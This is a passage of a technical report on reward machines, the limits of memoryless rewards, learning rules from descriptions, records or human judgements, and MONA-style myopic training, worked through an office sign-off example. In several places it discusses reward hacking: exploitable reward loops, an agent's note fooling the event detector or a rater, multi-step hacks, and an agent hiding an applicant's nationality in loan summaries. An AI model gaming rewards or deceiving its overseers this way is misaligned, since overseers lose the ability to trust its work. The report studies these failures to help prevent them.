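The word "every" causes a separate problem. If the agent opens file A, opens file B and closes A, then *close* has occurred after both openings, so the formula is true even though B is still open. Events in plain temporal logic are only true or false, so it cannot express "the same file". A designer can define separate events for each file, but then each extra file doubles the number of combinations the machine must track, as separate sign-offs did. Olivieri and colleagues replace the true-or-false events with conditions on data such as numbers and identifiers. This makes rules easier to write, but the part of their logic that they turn into rewards still produces a finite automaton, which cannot track an unlimited number of files. *A General Automata Model for First-Order Temporal Logics (Extended Version)* (2024) uses a more general kind of automaton for formulas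 about data. Formulas about the past also translate directly into deterministic automata of this kind, in which each input leads to exactly one next state.

### What a finite memory cannot hold

Toro Icarte and colleagues describe the reach of reward machines in three facts:

1. A machine with one memory state can express any Markovian reward.
2. A machine can express a non-Markovian reward if the reward depends on the history only through which of finitely many regular expressions the history matches.
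3. No machine can express a reward that depends on properties of the history beyond regular expressions, such as how many times the agent has reached a state.

Temporal logic with the operators above can express only some of the rules that the second fact allows. For example, a machine with two memory states can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, the task that Allchin's weakly trained network failed, but no formula in this logic can express that rule. Brafman and colleagues use a richer logic that combines temporal operators with regular expressions. It can express every rule that a finite automaton can check, without increasing the worst-case size of the machine.

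The counting example in the third fact needs care, because a machine can count up to a fixed limit. If the agent may send at most k reports, the machine needs one memory state for each number of reports sent so far, from 0 to k, plus Violated. Each send moves the machine to the next count, except that a send in state k moves it to Violated. This takes k + 2 memory states, or five for a limit of three sends. To enforce the original office rule as well, the machine must also track whether the agent is Clear or Restricted. That doubles the four counting states to eight, and a shared Violated state brings the total to nine.

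Suppose instead that each sign-off permits one send, and that the agent can save up sign-offs without limit. The agent may send whenever it has collected more sign-offs than it has used. No reward machine can enforce this rule.

Take any machine with N memory states, and consider N + 1 histories that consist of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N sign-offs. There are more histories than memory states, so two of them must end in the same memory state. Say that one has i sign-offs and the other has j, with i smaller than j. Continue both with i + 1 sends. The last send is forbidden after i sign-offs and allowed after j. But the machine was in the same memory state before the first send and received the same events afterwards, so it gives the last send the same reward in both histories. One of the two rewards is wrong. (The argument assumes that the environment's own state doesn't show how many sign-offs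 are left. If it did, the general version of the machine could use that.)

The proof depends on the words "without limit". An episode of at most 200 steps contains at most 200 sign-offs, so 201 memory states for the balance and one for Violated would be enough. Real episodes always end, so the third fact is less of a barrier than it sounds. But a table with 202 memory states is harder for people to check.

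A *counter machine* handles the same rule in a form that people can read. It has a finite set of memory states and a whole number c, which starts at 0. Each sign-off adds 1 to c. Each send subtracts 1 if c is above 0, and is a violation if c is 0. The reward is still Markovian once the state includes c, but the number of combined states is now unlimited. An algorithm that keeps a separate value for every state can't list them all, though a neural network can take c as an extra input.

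A counter records how many things are outstanding but not which ones. Suppose an agent may start a subtask inside a task, each under its own permission, and must close them in reverse order. If it opens A and then B, it must close B first. A counter would be at 2 whichever was opened last, so it would allow the agent to close either. A machine with a *stack* puts each new permission on top of the earlier ones and can read or remove only the top one, so it can reject an attempt to close A before B.

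More memory makes the machine harder to analyse. If the machine has one counter or one stack, a program can still work out whether any sequence of events leads it to a given memory state. A machine with two counters that it can test for zero can simulate any computer program, so no general method can answer that question. Toro Icarte and colleagues left memory beyond what regular expressions need to future work.

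### Tasks that no Markovian reward captures

A reward with no memory of earlier steps, called a Markovian reward, cannot capture every task. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for each of three ways a designer might state a task: naming a set of acceptable policies, ranking policies from better to worse, or ranking histories of a fixed length. A reward captures a set of acceptable policies if they all earn the same expected return from the start and every other policy earns less. It captures a ranking if the returns follow the same order.

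*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) repeats an earlier example with two states and the same two actions in each, where the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general reason why no Markovian reward can make only those two policies optimal. With a Markovian reward, any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies is also optimal. If it is optimal to take the first action in the left state and the second in the right, and also optimal to do the reverse, then it is optimal to take the first action in both, which the designer wanted to exclude. For the same reason, a Markovian reward can't express the task "always go in the same direction".

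A reward machine can express the direction task. It needs a starting state and one memory state for each direction, and it penalises any move that differs from the first. In the office example, the task is to rank two histories. The office machine ranks them correctly, whereas fixed scores for each action gave a tie.

Some tasks can't be expressed even with a reward machine's memory. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* gives another example, a task where the only optimal policy should be to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. Combining a reward machine with the environment produces an ordinary Markov decision process, which has an optimal policy that never randomises, so equal randomising can't be the only optimal policy. The task concerns how the agent's choices vary over many games, and a reward computed from one history at a time can't express a rule that compares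 several histories.

Human approval may have this problem too. Abel and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's rewards tended to depend on the learner's entire policy. For instance, an overseer who praises improvement might give the same action after the same history a high score early in training and a low score later, which no fixed reward machine would reproduce.

Abel and colleagues also developed algorithms that take a task of any of the three kinds and a finite environment, and in polynomial time either find a suitable Markovian reward or determine that none exists. A designer with a small enough model of the environment could therefore check whether a rule needs memory before building a machine for it.

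### "Never" and "eventually" without a time limit

Even a rule with a tiny machine can be impossible to learn with any guarantee if the run never ends and the agent doesn't know the environment's transition probabilities in advance.

The standard kind of guarantee is called *probably approximately correct*. The designer chooses a tolerated error ε and a tolerated probability of failure δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose chance of satisfying the rule is within ε of the best possible. The number of interactions it uses may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

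In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved that a formula is learnable in this sense, in every environment, if and only if its truth is always settled within some fixed number of steps. "Eventually" and "never" don't meet this condition on endless runs.

Their example has a waiting state and two actions. One action leads to a good place with a small probability p, the other leads to a bad place with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The agent doesn't know which action is which. For the rule "never reach the bad place", the right action satisfies it with certainty, while an agent that repeats the wrong action forever is certain to break it. Until the agent has seen at least one departure from the waiting state, it can only guess. Yang and colleagues show that the number of interactions N must satisfy

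N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ = 0.1, this comes to about 160 interactions if p is one in a hundred, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so no number of interactions fixed in advance is guaranteed to be enough. In experiments with existing algorithms on environments of this kind, the number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

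A time limit removes the problem, because mistakes about very rare events then make little difference to the result. If the run lasts 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the wrong action reaches the bad place with a probability of at most one in ten thousand.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, independently proved that safety rules on endless runs allow no such guarantee. They also found that discounting can make an agent prefer a route that may fail to one that is certain to succeed. Suppose an agent must eventually reach a goal and earns a reward of 1 when it does. One route gives a 90% chance of reaching the goal at the first step and no chance after that. Another gives a 0.5% chance at every step, so the agent is certain to get there eventually. With a discount of 0.99, the expected discounted reward is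 0.9 for the first route and only about 0.33 for the second, so the agent learns to take the first.

Alur and colleagues proved that, in some environments, every discounted reward machine favours the wrong policy under some transition probabilities. Their proof covers all discounted rewards over histories, whether or not they need only finite memory, and they say it adapts easily to safety rules. Using the long-run average reward per step avoids the problem for "eventually" and "never" rules, but no single machine with average rewards works in all environments for "infinitely often" rules.

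Some of these obstacles can be overcome if the designer knows more about the environment. Yang and colleagues point to methods that work when the smallest transition probability is known in advance. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) presents an algorithm that needs a number of samples polynomial in the usual parameters and the environment's *recurrence time*, which is roughly how long a finite run must be to resemble an infinite one. This is compatible with the impossibility proof because the recurrence time can be arbitrarily long.

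An office agent can learn to satisfy rules about order if its episodes have a known maximum length. Even "every opened file is eventually closed" is settled by a fixed step, because the episode must end by that step. Learning can still take many interactions, since the number needed grows with the number of states, including those that the machine's memory adds.

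## Can the machine be generated or learned instead of written by hand?

Turning a formula into a machine only helps an overseer who can already state the rule exactly. Other overseers may have just a paragraph of instructions, a log of past episodes with their rewards, or a sense of which episodes went well. Researchers have built reward machines, or something close to them, from each of these.

### From a description of the task

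*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) uses foundation models (large general-purpose models such as GPT-4o) to write the whole machine. A generator model writes the memory states, transitions and rewards from a description of the task. A critic model then looks for missing events, unreachable states and rewards that an agent could exploit, and the generator revises its draft. The models write the event detectors in the same way, as short Python functions. A person can replace the critic in any round.

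The detectors are short because the tasks are simulations. A detector checks whether the agent holds a key by reading the simulator's record of what the agent is carrying. An office has no such record of whether a sign-off is genuine, unless the sign-off goes through software that the agent can't write to.

People had to correct the language models' work in three of the seven groups of tasks the paper lists. In one, the agent had to fetch a key and unlock a door, but the first machine had no transition for dropping the key. In another, the intermediate rewards were too sparse. In the robot-arm tasks, the agent learned to grasp an object without moving it, so a person rescaled the rewards. Nobody corrected the 1,000 machines generated for a further set of tasks, and only another language model judged those machines.

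A mistake much like the dropped key could happen in the office task. A model might draft a machine in which a sign-off leads to a state called Approved, where the agent may send reports for the rest of the episode. This machine leaves out the requirement for a new sign-off after a new confidential read. The twelve histories of the small office task wouldn't reveal the mistake, because each contains only one read, at the start. To catch it, a tester would have to think of trying the sequence "read, sign off, read, send".

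*RM-VLM* reports a stricter check, which a generated machine passes only if it gives the same output as an expert's machine on every possible sequence of events. A language model first listed the events needed for a set of tasks, then wrote a machine for each task. Of 120 generated machines, 114 passed, and the other six were malformed, which is easy to notice. When the model received the expert's list of events, all 120 passed. These are good results, but the tasks were short instructions, such as picking up three boxes in a given order, with none of the exceptions that an office rulebook would contain.

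An overseer who needs a reward machine usually has no expert-written version to compare a generated one with. The overseer could instead have a model also write the rule as a formula, convert the formula into a second machine by the standard procedure, and use a program to search for a sequence of events on which the two machines' outputs differ. This would catch slips, but not a misunderstanding shared by the first machine and the formula.

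*RM-VLM* uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, as the event detector. In one grid-world task, the agent had to visit six objects, with red ones before blue ones and blue ones before green ones. Agents trained on such a model's judgement of the whole task almost never succeeded. When the model only had to detect single events and a machine kept track of the order, agents succeeded 98% of the time. Experts supplied the machines in this comparison. The task is small and simulated, but the result supports dividing the work between overseer and automaton, as the office machine does. Detection is the weak point. On a task that involved closing a drawer and a window and then locking both, agents succeeded 53% of the time, against 97% with perfect event labels.

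### From recorded histories and rewards

Now suppose that an overseer has scored many steps correctly but nobody has written down the rule. A program can look for a machine that would have given the same rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* describes the basic search:

1. Try to find a machine with one memory state that reproduces every recorded reward.
2. If none exists, try two memory states, then three, and so on.
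3. Train the agent with the first machine that fits.
4. If a new reward contradicts the machine, add that history to the record and search again.

For each size, the program writes the requirements as logical conditions and passes them to a constraint solver, which either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. The conditions are that the machine begins in its starting state, that each event leads from a given memory state to exactly one next state, and that the rewards match.

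If the record is the twelve office histories, one memory state isn't enough, because sending earns +1 in some histories and −5 in others. Two are enough, because every episode ends with the third step, so nothing in the record requires a separate Violated state. One solution, with the states Clear and Restricted, even handles "read, sign off, read, send" correctly, because the sign-off returns the machine to its starting state, where the record already shows the effect of a confidential read. The preference for small machines therefore avoids the mistake in the language model's hypothetical draft.

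But no history in the record contains two confidential reads, so nothing determines where a second read should lead from Restricted. The solver may choose Clear, in which case the machine would approve a report that the agent sends after two confidential reads and no sign-off. This error is typical of inferred machines, which fit every recorded history but may be wrong about the rest. More exploration eventually corrects it, but only if the agent tries the sequence and the overseer scores it properly. This exploration is best done in a simulated office, because the agent must break the rule for the program to learn the penalty.

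The basic search also assumes that rewards contain no noise. If an overseer gives two identical histories different scores, no machine can reproduce both. If the histories differ slightly, the search may add memory states just to explain the noise. A *stochastic reward machine* therefore outputs a probability distribution for each step instead of a fixed number. The search accepts a machine if every recorded reward r is close enough to the mean μ that the machine assigns to that step:

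|r − μ| ≤ ε

The developer has to know the noise bound ε in advance. In one experiment, an agent had to find equipment, mine ore and take it to a market with fluctuating prices, while avoiding traps. Over ten runs, the new method learned the best policy, while the older method kept inferring larger machines until it ran out of time. Without noise, the two methods did equally well.

A tolerance can also keep the search from finding a rule. Suppose an overseer's scores for permitted sends range from 0 to 1, while those for forbidden sends all fall between 0.1 and 0.2. With ε = 0.5, a single mean of 0.5 fits both, so the search need not separate Clear from Restricted, even though their average scores differ. The guarantee that the method eventually finds the right machine assumes that such cases don't occur.

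Both versions still need someone to supply the event detector. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes that requirement by putting conditions on the raw state directly into the transitions. A transition might apply when the agent's horizontal position is at least 5 and less than 6. The developer supplies only a template, such as "each coordinate lies in some interval", and the solver finds the numbers along with the rest of the machine.

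On a grid with whole-number positions, the learned machine gave the same rewards as the true one in every episode that could occur. With continuous positions, it misplaced the edges of one room, which was one unit wide, by at most about 0.002, but the agent still performed well. An ordinary deep-learning agent that saw its last 100 states did poorly, although those states should have contained everything it needed.

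Intervals can describe positions and speeds, but not whether a paragraph is confidential. If the office software gave each file a sensitivity level from 1 to 5, a solver could find that the rule applies at level 3 and above. Someone or something would still have to assign the levels, which is the same task the detector performs.

### From people's judgements

An overseer may recognise a bad episode without being able to state the rule. The usual approach is to collect judgements, fit a *reward model* that predicts them, and train the agent on its predictions. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) point out in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* that such models typically assume a person scores each step independently and adds up the scores.

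A rater who watches an episode from the beginning and sees the agent open a confidential file will still have it in mind when the agent sends the report. The resulting label is non-Markovian because it depends on the rater's memory of earlier steps, which the reward model lacks.

The office numbers show what happens if a memoryless model has to fit such labels. Suppose a person gives each of the twelve histories its correct total, and the model has one fixed score per action, chosen to minimise the squared error over all twelve. The best fit then has these properties:

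- Sending scores 1.0 less than holding the report.
- Reading the confidential file scores 1.8 less than reading the public one.
- Obtaining a sign-off scores 1.4 more than carrying on without one.

An agent trained on these scores would read the public file, obtain a sign-off it doesn't need, and hold the report. The model predicts a total of 2.0 for this history, but the person gave it 0. The person's highest-rated history scored 1.2, but the model predicts −0.8 for it. Two of the six sends in the data were breaches, each with a 5-point penalty, and the model can only spread that penalty over the actions involved. If breaches were rarer in the data, the error would be in the opposite direction, as in the earlier example where one send in ten was forbidden.

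Early and colleagues add a hidden state h, which the model updates at each step:

G = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁), where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

G is the person's score for the whole episode, R is the reward for one step, and δ updates the hidden state h. This is nearly a reward machine with h as its memory state, except that h is a short list of numbers that can take any value, and nobody specifies which events matter. A recurrent neural network, which passes information from each step to the next, learns R, δ and the starting value of h from the episode scores alone.

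They tested this on five tasks. In one, entering a treasure zone earned nothing unless the agent had already collected a key elsewhere, and the state showed only the agent's position. Agents trained with the learned rewards and hidden state matched, and sometimes beat, agents that had the true ones. However, a program produced the labels because experiments with people are expensive, so the results show that the method can recover a clean rule from clean labels. People's scores may also reflect mood, or a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end. A model with a hidden state can learn those habits as easily as the rule about sign-offs, and it cannot distinguish which of them the overseer would endorse.

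*Preference Transformer* (2023) learns rewards from real human choices between two segments of behaviour. Its model gives each step a reward that can depend on the history and a weight for that step's importance, and it predicts people's choices from the weighted sums. Agents trained on the learned rewards solved complex navigation, locomotion and robotic manipulation tasks. Part of the network is bidirectional, so it can use later steps of a segment when it processes an earlier one. MONA bans that kind of hindsight, so anyone who adapted the model to score single actions for MONA approval would have to make sure that each score used nothing that came after the action.

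How much data does it take to learn from a rater whose memory is hidden? Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, analyse a general model in which the rater has an unseen internal state and may give feedback at several steps of an episode. Reward machines are a special case. One of their methods needs a number of episodes that grows roughly as

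(poly(H, S, A) + p² d_E d_C) / ε²

to get within ε of the best policy. H is the number of steps in an episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and p is the number of steps with feedback. The two d terms measure how varied the rater's possible reward functions are. Treating the whole history as the state would replace the polynomial with something exponential in H. The d terms can themselves become very large, though. If the rater's internal state is updated step by step, as a reward machine's is, another of their guarantees can be exponentially better.

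Their example is a combination lock that clicks after each digit if the combination is correct so far. With six digits and ten options for each, someone who hears no clicks may need a million attempts, while someone who hears every click needs at most 60. In their version, the clicks are sometimes too faint to hear. Feedback on each step can make a rule about order much easier to learn if it takes the earlier steps into account.

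All of these methods learn what the rater believes about the history, which may differ from what happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses feedback from people who see only some of an agent's behaviour and fill in the rest from their beliefs. Training on this feedback favours behaviour that looks good given those beliefs. If a rater mistakes the agent's own note for a manager's sign-off, even a reward model with a perfect memory will learn to count the note as a sign-off.

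### An automaton in place of the rater

An automaton can also take over the judging. In *reinforcement learning from automaton feedback*, which Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025) present in *RLAF*, it compares pairs of histories, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. The simplest version scores a history τ by

score(τ) = w_s N(τ) − w_d d(τ)

N is the number of subgoals the agent completed in the right order, and d is the distance to the next subgoal. The weight w_s is much larger than w_d, so distance matters mainly when two histories have the same number of completed subgoals. The score only determines which history is better. The reward model then learns to give the better history a total reward at least a fixed margin higher than the other's. The model takes the automaton's current state as an input, so it doesn't have to infer the relevant history.

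A designer who already has the automaton may still have reason to learn the rewards instead of writing them in. Alinejad and colleagues argue that people find it hard to choose the numbers, and the robot arm that grasped objects and went no further is an example. In a dungeon game, they found that the scores of 200 histories had a correlation of 0.87 with the reward earned and 0.92 with the number of subgoals completed. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the scoring formula they cite for this test includes the number of completed subgoals. In a better test, they let a trained agent continue from where each of 200 partial histories stopped. It finished the task 94% of the time after histories with above-median scores and 73% of the time after the others.

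Rankings don't show how much worse it is to break a prohibition than to follow it, which matters when an agent has to weigh a small chance of a breach against a likely gain. An automaton can rank every episode that breaches the office rule below every episode that doesn't, but a reward model trained on those rankings might score a forbidden send only slightly below holding the report. The office table gives a forbidden send a 5-point penalty. The scoring formula also counts only progress, so a designer would have to add a term for breaches.

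### What an overseer can inspect

An overseer can read all of a generated machine, including the detectors' code, and doing so can reveal flaws. Creus Castanyer and colleagues give the condition that no loop through the memory states may have a positive total reward, because an agent could exploit such a loop by repeating it. They state that all their machines meet this condition. But the robot-arm machine in their appendix gives +0.2 for reaching the object, +0.4 for grasping it and −0.4 for dropping it, which returns the machine to its starting state. An overseer who adds the three rewards can see that each round earns 0.2. The trained agents succeeded at most of the tasks, so they don't seem to have settled into this loop.

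The same appendix shows why the overseer should inspect the version that runs. As written, the machine for a Minecraft-like game rewards only collecting wood, because the rewards for stone, iron and diamond are assigned to transitions that the machine doesn't have. The agent still learned the full sequence, so the program probably used a different version.

An inferred machine is just as readable, and Krug and Neider's version shows the conditions on each transition as inequalities. The table doesn't show which cells are backed by evidence, but a developer can add a count of how often the recorded histories used each cell. If the count is zero, as it is for the second confidential read in the office, the solver filled in that cell without evidence, and a person should fill it in instead.

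Reward models learned from human judgements have no table to read. Early and colleagues limited the hidden state to two numbers so that they could plot it, which is practical when there are only one or two things to remember. *Preference Transformer* gives importance weights, which show which steps influenced a prediction but not why. For larger models, an overseer mostly has to test behaviour, for example by scoring the same actions in two orders and checking whether the score for sending changes as it should. Rewards learned from automaton feedback are just as hard to interpret, but the automaton is readable and can supply the correct ranking for as many such pairs as the overseer wants to try.

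## How does a short-sighted learner handle a rule that spans several steps?

Suppose the overseer's reward machine encodes the office rule correctly and the event detector never makes a mistake. Every step then earns the right reward, given what happened before it. But one-step training ignores what happens afterwards, and a sign-off brings no benefit until the agent sends the report.

### The office task under both kinds of training

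The table below is this report's own calculation, using the rewards of the office machine and the small task with three steps and no discount. The agent can see the machine's memory state and learns perfectly, meaning that in every situation it ends up taking the action its training favours most.

| Training | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-horizon | Reads the confidential file, +0.3 | Obtains a sign-off, −0.1 | Sends, +1 | 1.2 |
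| One-step | Reads the confidential file, +0.3 | Carries on, 0 | Holds, 0 | 0.3 |
| One-step, report already scheduled | Reads the confidential file, +0.3 | Carries on, 0 | Report goes out, −5 | −4.7 |

Full-horizon training finds the history with the highest total, which beats the best route through the public file by only 0.1.

Under one-step training, the agent compares only the rewards available at the current step. In step 1, reading the confidential file earns more than reading the public one, so the agent reads it and the machine moves to Restricted. In step 2, carrying on earns 0, writing a note earns −0.05 and obtaining a sign-off earns −0.1, so the agent carries on. In step 3, sending the report earns −5 and holding it earns 0, so the agent holds it.

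This agent obeys the rule, which is an improvement on approval without memory, where a forbidden send earned 0.8 and training reinforced it. But the agent is useless for office work because nobody ever receives its reports.

In the last row, someone has already scheduled the report to go out at step 3, and the agent can't cancel it. The first two steps offer the same rewards as before, so the agent makes the same choices, and the report goes out while the machine is in Restricted. More training would not help, because the penalty comes at a step where the agent has no choice, and one-step training never applies it to the earlier step where the agent had one. Full-horizon training does, and still reaches 1.2.

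### Where the penalty falls

A reward machine that follows the rule as written gives the penalty at the step that completes the violation. Its memory records whether the agent has read anything confidential since the last sign-off, but not whether the agent will go on to send something. To penalize the preparation, someone has to predict whether a send will follow.

For some rules, short-sightedness doesn't matter. If the agent always has a permitted action that earns more reward than the forbidden one, a one-step learner never breaks the rule. In the original office task, holding the report is such an action. Short-sightedness becomes a problem when the agent can reach a position where every available action leads to a violation.

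A deadline can have the same effect as a scheduled send. Suppose the agent must close a file within ten steps of opening it, and closing takes three steps because the software has to save and upload the file first. If other work gives a little more reward at each step than closing the file, a one-step learner will put off closing it until it is too late.

A designer who anticipates the problem can change the table. In the scheduled task, a penalty of 5 for ending step 2 in Restricted would make the agent obtain the sign-off. But the designer has then looked ahead on the agent's behalf, and would have to do so again for every other way a violation can become unavoidable. In the original task, the same penalty would also punish an agent that read the file and then rightly dropped the job.

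Another option is for training to also count the next step's reward. In step 2, the agent would then compare 0.9 for obtaining a sign-off and sending with 0 for carrying on and holding, and it would reach 1.2 without help from the overseer. This works because the send comes straight after the sign-off. If twenty harmless steps came between them, the training horizon would have to cover all twenty, and a longer horizon gives the agent more opportunities for multi-step reward hacking.

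A slightly longer horizon isn't always better, either. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which a one-step learner gets the highest possible return, 91, while a two-step learner gets −91 because it picks the route with the higher return over the first two steps, which is much worse over all three.

### Adding the overseer's forecast

MONA keeps the learner's horizon short and uses approval to account for later steps. In this example, the machine's reward is the immediate reward rᴵ, and the approval rᴬ is the total reward that the overseer expects from the remaining steps. The overseer can calculate rᴬ by working backwards. After step 2, the best choice in Clear is to send, which earns 1, and the best choice in Restricted is to hold, which earns 0. After step 1, an agent in Clear can carry on and send, for a total of 1, while an agent in Restricted can obtain a sign-off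 and then send, for a total of −0.1 + 1 = 0.9.

| Memory state | Value after step 1 | Value after step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 1 |
| Restricted | 0.9 | 0 |

The agent's training reward for an action is the machine's reward plus the value of the memory state that the action leads to. Nothing follows step 3, so approval there is 0.

| Step and memory state | Action | Machine's reward | Approval | Training reward |
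|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1, Clear | Read the confidential file | 0.3 | 0.9 | **1.2** |
| | Read the public file | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Step 2, Restricted | Obtain a sign-off | −0.1 | 1 | **0.9** |
| | Write a note | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| | Carry on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 3, Clear | Send | 1 | 0 | **1** |
| | Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent takes the action in bold at each step. It reads the confidential file, obtains the sign-off and sends the report, and the machine's rewards add up to 1.2, as they do under full-horizon training. (Adding up the last column would be a mistake, because each figure in bold already includes the reward for sending.)

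In the scheduled task, the Restricted state is worth −5 after step 2, because the report will go out whatever the agent does. The agent therefore gets a training reward of −5 if it carries on in step 2. The forecast thus puts the penalty on the last step where the agent could have prevented the violation.

Under MONA, the overseer has to set the approval without waiting to see what the action leads to. So far this has made no difference because the person always agrees to sign off. Suppose instead that the person agrees with probability q, and that asking costs 0.1 either way. The approval for asking is then q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, even in an episode where the person refuses. Asking is worthwhile if q is above 0.1. Reading the confidential file is better than reading the public one only if

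0.3 + (q − 0.1) > 1.1

which means that q must be above 0.9. To approve the right file in step 1, the overseer needs a fairly good idea of how often the person says yes in step 2.

### Why a forecast can replace a long horizon

Farquhar and colleagues prove two general results about this kind of approval for a one-step learner, where the approval for an action equals the expected value of the state it leads to. The *value* of a state is the total reward that some policy would collect from there on.

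- If the values are those of an optimal policy, the learner's policy is optimal too.
- If the values are those of an expert's policy, the learner's policy earns at least as much as the expert's from every state.

Both results follow from standard theorems of reinforcement learning. For episodes of limited length, a direct proof works backwards from the last step.

Let x be the full state: the environment's state s, the memory state u and the number of steps left. Let Vᴱ(x) be the value of x if the expert acts from then on, and Vᴸ(x) its value if the learner does. In x, the expert takes action aᴱ. The learner takes the action aᴸ that maximises

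r(x, a) + E[Vᴱ(x′) | a]

where r is the machine's expected reward for the step and x′ is the next full state.

On the last step, nothing follows, so the learner takes the action with the highest reward, and that is at least as good as the expert's action. Now suppose the learner does at least as well as the expert from every state with k steps left, and consider a state x with k + 1 steps left. Then

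Vᴸ(x) = r(x, aᴸ) + E[Vᴸ(x′) | aᴸ]

 ≥ r(x, aᴸ) + E[Vᴱ(x′) | aᴸ]

 ≥ r(x, aᴱ) + E[Vᴱ(x′) | aᴱ]

 = Vᴱ(x)

The first inequality holds because x′ has k steps left, where the learner does at least as well as the expert. The second holds because aᴸ maximises this expression, so the expert's action can't give more. The result therefore holds for k + 1 steps and, by induction, for the whole episode. With a discount, each expectation is multiplied by γ and the argument stays the same.

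The result about optimal policies follows because a policy that does at least as well as an optimal expert from every state must also be optimal.

### Learning from an imperfect expert

Suppose a cautious expert always reads the public file, obtains a sign-off it doesn't need and sends the report, for a total of 1.0. If this expert takes over after step 1, it will obtain a sign-off and send the report from either state, so Clear and Restricted are both worth 0.9. In step 1, the learner compares 0.3 + 0.9 for the confidential file with 0.1 + 0.9 for the public file, and reads the confidential file. It then obtains the sign-off and sends the report, for a total of 1.2, so the overseer has trained an agent that does better than the expert whose forecasts it learned from.

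Another expert never asks for sign-offs. It reads the public file, carries on and sends the report, for a total reward of 1.1. In Restricted, this expert would carry on and then hold the report, so Restricted is worth 0 after step 1. The learner compares 0.3 for the confidential file with 1.1 for the public one, so it chooses the public file and does no better than the expert.

The plan worth 1.2 differs from this expert's plan in two places. Reading the confidential file raises the total reward only if a sign-off follows, and the expert forecasts that none will. Approval based on an expert's values lets the learner find any single change that would raise the total reward if the expert took over afterwards, but it can miss two changes that raise it only when made together. This limit also helps prevent multi-step reward hacks, although here it rules out a harmless plan.

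The overseer could overcome the limit by updating the forecasts. If the machine were in Restricted at step 2, the trained agent would ask for a sign-off, because that step's approval favours it. A forecast based on the agent's own policy would therefore value Restricted at 0.9 after step 1, and a second round of training would find the plan worth 1.2. But repeating these rounds amounts to policy iteration, a standard method for full-horizon optimisation. The agent could then also find plans that the original expert would not have understood.

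### What the guarantees assume

The proof requires exact forecasts and perfect learning, which means the learner must choose well even in situations it rarely meets. Suppose the overseer approves the confidential read because a sign-off should follow, but the agent has not yet learned to ask for one. The agent then reads the file and gets stuck, for a total of 0.3. Reading the public file would have given it 1.1. In the scheduled task, the agent ends up with −4.7.

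"Optimal" here means optimal for the reward the machine gives. If a note could fool the detector, a learner with perfect foresight about that reward would favour writing the note.

The forecast also has to depend on the environment state and the memory state together because, as Toro Icarte and colleagues note, the rewards are Markovian only for the pair. Suppose an overseer forecasts from the screen alone, and the screen looks the same whichever file the agent read and whether or not anyone signed off. Every action available in step 2 then leads to the same forecast, say v:

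- obtain a sign-off: −0.1 + v
- write a note: −0.05 + v
- carry on: 0 + v

Carrying on scores higher for any value of v. In step 1 the forecasts cancel out in the same way, so the agent reads the confidential file. Foresight that ignores the memory state therefore doesn't change the agent's behavior here. The agent acts exactly as it did without approval and scores 0.3, or −4.7 if the report is scheduled.

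The memory state alone doesn't determine value either. Restricted is worth 0.9 after step 1 if the only person who can sign off is there, but 0 if that person has gone home. The number of steps left also matters, because Restricted loses all its value between step 1 and step 2 even when the person is there.

### How much the overseer has to know

If approval equaled the true value of every action, the method would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning, as Filan remarked in the interview with Lindner. A cautious developer may therefore not want everything that the theorem about ideal foresight guarantees, because a learner with such approval will also find any reward hack that increases reward. MONA's protection against such hacks depends on the overseer withholding credit from plans they don't understand.

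Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to make the forecast. In one of the safest, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves actions that would help them do it. This restricts the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. The researchers expect that it will often be better for the overseer to predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next.

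The overseer could also delegate the forecast to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, but would then need to be careful about exactly what it forecasts. In one MONA experiment, an agent summarised loan applications and could hide the applicant's nationality in the wording. Traders who noticed the hidden information might correctly predict a high reward without mentioning that the agent had earned it in a forbidden way. MONA rules out the most extreme option, which is to compute approval from the final result.

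Judging an action takes less knowledge than thinking of it. Lindner said he finds it much easier to evaluate research proposals than to come up with them, and often recognises a great idea he wouldn't have had. He hopes this gap will let overseers train agents better than themselves. Filan suggested measuring the gap in the board game Go by training a program with a good amateur's judgement of positions as the approval, then seeing how far the program surpasses the amateur.

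An error in the office overseer's forecasts matters only if it changes which action scores highest. In step 2, the agent obtains the sign-off as long as the overseer rates Clear more than 0.1 above Restricted, and the true difference is 1. The margin in step 1 is much smaller. An overseer who rates Restricted at 0.75 instead of 0.9 will steer the agent to the public file, but that mistake reduces the total reward by only 0.1.

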